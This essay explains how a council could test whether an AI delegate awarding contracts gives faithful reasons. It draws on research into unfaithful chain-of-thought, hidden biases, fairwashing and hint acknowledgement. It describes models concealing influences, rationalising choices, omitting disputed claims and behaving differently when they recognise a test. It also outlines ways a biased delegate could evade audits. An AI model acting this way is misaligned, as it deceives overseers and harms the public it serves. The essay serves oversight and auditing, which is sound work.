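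The committee should also ask the delegate beforehand what would have changed its mind. If an account mentions several causes, Wang warns against giving it credit for whichever one later fits the data. A statement praising A's durability, punctuality, experience and innovation could fit almost any result, while a prediction that B would have won if A's roads lasted 11 years could turn out wrong.

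The closest experiment to this test had mixed results. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small language models quiz questions with several candidate answers, such as films, and a short profile of each. Each model picked an answer and said what was missing from the profile of a candidate it had ruled out. One model said it had ruled out a 1921 film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

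Most cases were less clear-cut. In one comparison of three models on about 380 questions, there were 25 cases where the missing fact changed the model's decision and the irrelevant sentence didn't, and 7 where the reverse happened. The stated reasons seemed to matter somewhat. Three other models showed no clear effect, with 10 cases of the first kind and 6 of the second.

In a version with six candidates, the model switched to the rejected candidate in 36 cases when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to that candidate's profile, but switched in only 9 when the sentence was added to a candidate the model had never mentioned. Editing a close rival's profile can therefore change the choice even when the edit is irrelevant, so the city would need comparison runs with such edits, for example a new office address for B. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the models' stated reasons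 caused their original choices.

About a third of the models' specific complaints were wrong, because the profile contained the fact they said was missing. A clerk could catch that kind of error by reading the bids.

### Changing something the delegate didn't mention

If the staff suspect that the delegate favours Firm S, they can swap the names on S's bid and a rival's. A delegate that judges the bids on merit should still choose the better bid under its new name, while one that favours S should choose whichever bid has S's name on it. The staff would have to give both firms the same track record in the documents, or the delegate could reasonably prefer S for its reputation.

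In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. One language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested attributes that might sway a decision. For each attribute, the researchers then produced two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. They reported a hidden bias if the flips clearly favoured one direction and the model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of them.

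They found many such biases, mostly shifts of between 2 and 6 percentage points. Two models approved loan applications with a formal tone more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A delegate with the same bias would favour firms that hire good bid writers. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. Given two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that application.

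The researchers needed up to 2,500 applications to find these effects. With 200, the religious bias would have been only about 1.4 standard deviations from zero, which could easily be chance. But the city doesn't have to wait for 2,500 real contracts, because its staff can make altered copies of old ones.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to be biased and to hide it. They caught 34 of the 40 biases. The method can only find biases that a person or model proposes testing. An altered application may also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend, and they discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for that reason.

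The hidden factor may lie outside the bids. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that screen job applications, describes a case where a request from someone inside the company got a rejected applicant shortlisted. The system's assessment of the same résumé changed to match. To check for this kind of influence, the city could give a clean copy of the delegate only the bids and the published criteria, then compare its awards with the real ones.

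### Committing before the bids arrive

The committee could also make a false reason harder to construct by fixing the criteria in advance. Suppose A scores 7 for price, 9 for durability and 8 for punctuality, while B scores 8, 7 and 8:

| Weights for price, durability and punctuality | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 7.95 | 7.65 |
| 55%, 20%, 25% | 7.65 | 7.80 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable. A delegate that chooses between them after reading the bids can thereby choose the winner, then explain the award by the weights it actually used.

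Even when a delegate writes its reasons before its verdict, those reasons may not have caused the verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) explains that a model may settle on an answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. Overseers can test for this by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. If a delegate names the same winner after one page as after four, the last three pages probably didn't cause the award.

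Asking for reasons first may still affect the choice. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions about affordable housing directly or after giving a brief explanation. Answers from the two versions differed in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons. Some of that difference was probably random, because the researchers ran each version separately with settings that allow answers to vary.

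A stricter procedure makes the model fix its evidence as well. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models judge pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. Labels said that a language model had written one and older software the other. The researchers showed the judges swapped labels, then revealed the true ones, and counted how many verdicts changed:

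| Procedure | Changed verdicts after the labels changed | Called the pair a tie when there were no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 76–85% | almost never |
| Reasoning under four set criteria | 76–82% | 71–84% |
| Notes with quotations, locked before scoring | 5–22% | 82–94% |

Fixed criteria alone hardly reduced the revisions. Locking the notes did reduce them, but Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It would also help if the delegate admitted when two bids were tied, because the committee would then know which contracts to watch.

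A committed delegate can still help S. It could propose weights that suit S before any bids arrive, because it knows what S is usually good at. The councillors could prevent this by choosing the weights themselves. The delegate could also skew the scores in S's favour, which the councillors could reduce by having another system score the bids without the firms' names.

### Counting the awards

The last test needs no experiment on the delegate. In the earlier example, Firm S made one of three equally defensible bids on 120 of the city's 200 contracts. Without favouritism, its number of wins should follow the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 120 flips of a coin that lands heads a third of the time:

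expected wins = 120 × 1/3 = 40

standard deviation = √(120 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 5.2

| Wins for S | Standard deviations above 40 | Chance of at least this many without favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.0 | about 1 in 5 |
| 50 | 1.9 | about 1 in 30 |
| 54 | 2.7 | about 1 in 200 |
| 60 | 3.9 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 120 | 15.5 | effectively none |

If S won all 120, the result would clearly not be luck. A total of 54 wins is weaker evidence, but still worth investigating. No single statement would have revealed either pattern.

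The staff should be careful with a figure like 54. If they check 30 firms, there is roughly a 15% chance that at least one will look this suspicious by luck.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the committee suspected before the count. If it already thought there was a 10% chance that S was winning 45% of these contracts, 54 wins would have a likelihood ratio of about 33 and raise that chance to 79%. But 45% is the rate that best fits 54 wins, and choosing it after the count would repeat the mistake of the investor who accepted a convenient turning point in an entrepreneur's record. If the committee had instead considered every rate from a third to 100% equally likely, the ratio would be about 5.7, and its 10% suspicion would rise only to 39%.

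The calculation also assumes that the three bids were equally good. If S deserved to win 40% of the time, we would expect 48 wins, and 54 would be unremarkable. Someone other than the delegate should therefore decide which contracts are close, preferably before anyone knows who won.

If a delegate gave S ten extra awards a year, S would win 50, which might not stand out in a single year. Over four years, S would win 200 of 480 contracts instead of about 160, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the expected number. The excess becomes easier to detect over time because the extra wins add up faster than chance variation does.

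### A respectable rule for a suspicious pattern

When the staff present their count, the delegate could reply with a general rule that seems to explain its awards. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can "fairwash" a biased model by searching for a simple, fair-looking rule that agrees with the model on most decisions and presenting that rule as the explanation.

Suppose the delegate offers a rule that uses only price, durability and punctuality and picks the actual winner in 190 of the 200 contracts. The other ten contracts may still be evidence of favouritism, even though the rule fits the rest. If S was one of three equally good bidders for each of the ten and won them all, the chance of that happening without favouritism is about 1 in 59,000.

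The delegate could look for a different rule whose exceptions are spread among several firms, but it would have more trouble fitting a rule to awards it hasn't made yet. The staff should therefore write the rule down and check how well it predicts the next fifty awards.

### Inconsistent pairs

*Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) explains why a reason given for a single decision is hard to disprove. Suppose a nightclub bouncer turns people away because of their race but tells one of them that the club doesn't allow trainers. The guest is wearing trainers, so the explanation fits, and nothing in that refusal reveals the lie. If the bouncer then lets in someone else wearing trainers, the two decisions can't both follow from the rule. The paper shows that inconsistent pairs like this can expose a false explanation when a single decision can't, although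 an outsider may need many attempts to find one.

If two of the city's real awards contradict each other, the delegate can usually find some difference between the contracts, as lawyers do with precedents. It can't do that if the staff create two cases that differ only in the order of the bids.

An earlier experiment with the same lead author as *Biases in the Blind Spot* used pairs like this. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and the reverse. They asked 15 leading models each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question.

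The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Models sometimes gave the same film two different release dates, which let them answer both questions the same way. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two answers that each sounded sensible by itself. It denied that a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, saying that India is in the northern hemisphere. It then denied that the salt flat was south of the river, saying that they were too far apart to compare.

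The researchers can't rule out that different wording simply changed which facts the models recalled. The very low rates for some models are encouraging, but these questions had right answers. A delegate choosing between two defensible bids has much more room to rationalise than a model that has learned when two films came out.

### How often models admit an influence

Researchers can also plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026) recounts the history of this method in *Lie to Me*. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models often followed the suggestion without mentioning it in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7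 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models trained to exploit hints for reward admitted doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 newer or less-studied models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted this share better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that played on their tendency to agree with people 53.9% of the time, which was below the average for all hints. The exact figures are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same responses changed the overall rate by up to 12.9 percentage points.

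These rates determine how much the committee can learn when the delegate mentions no improper influence on an award. Suppose the committee is already 90% confident that there was none. If the delegate would admit such an influence 25% of the time, its silence raises that confidence only to 92%. If it would admit one 89.9% of the time, its silence raises the confidence to about 99%. But the models in these tests had no reason to hide the hints, whereas a delegate that wanted S to win would have a reason to hide that preference.

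Which text the committee reads also matters. In a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The delegate's four pages are a final answer, so the city should insist on seeing the working notes too.

Working notes can also be incomplete. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim. Models trained to be helpful and safe reported the claim 4 to 32 percentage points less accurately when they disagreed with it. When GPT-4o altered a claim, it most often discussed style or structure in its reasoning without mentioning the change. The gap nearly disappeared on subjects where the models had no firm belief, which may include most road surfacing. Still, a delegate that doubted A's durability figures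 might leave them out of its summary without telling the committee.

### What explanations do predict

Hints are a severe test because researchers design them to catch models out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, which is close to what the committee wants to know.

They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions built from data on patients, employees and bank customers, among others, and dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Five other models then had to predict each model's answer to a similar question in which one or two details differed. They predicted first with only the original answer, and then with the explanation too. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

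gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportion by which explanations reduce errors, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would be a gain of one-third. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues also ran a test close to the comparison suggested earlier for the city, in which a second system writes reasons for an award it didn't make. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. This lowered the gains by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, they fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. But the substitutes still delivered about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the explanations'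 usefulness didn't come from self-knowledge.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were bad enough to lead all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. If 7% of the delegate's 200 statements were that misleading, the committee would have 14 such statements on file.

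Gains varied widely by subject, from 42.8% on predicting diabetes to 6.0% on the car dilemmas. An award that depends on how much durability is worth may be more like the dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport, and that good average results can't guarantee safety in the worst case. Their findings are better evidence about a delegate that is unaware of its biases than about one that hides them.

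### Delegates that recognise a test

All the experiments on altered bids assume that the delegate behaves the same way when the contract is real. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which leading models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, and Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that their models had recognised one. A delegate might suspect a test because a road firm's bid gives no durability figures, or because it has already seen the tender in the public record. It could then judge that contract fairly and show favouritism on the next one.

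The staff can make tests harder to spot by altering plausible details and sending test contracts through the same system as real ones. They might also look for signs of suspicion in the delegate's working notes, but the notes may not show everything. Young cites research showing that models can hide information in their written reasoning in a form people can't read.

Existing tests may also miss the most likely kind of deception. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that all tested for false statements, but only 18% tested for omissions. Only three touched on true statements that mislead, and none focused on them. A delegate could pass most of these tests and still give the committee twelve true advantages of a bad firm.

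Auditors don't need to fool the delegate when they count real awards, because the delegate can't help S without adding to S's total. It could keep that total just below the number that would alarm the auditors, but this would still limit how many contracts it could divert. The count wouldn't help with a single large contract, such as a thirty-year deal to run the city's water supply, because the delegate would need to favour S only once.
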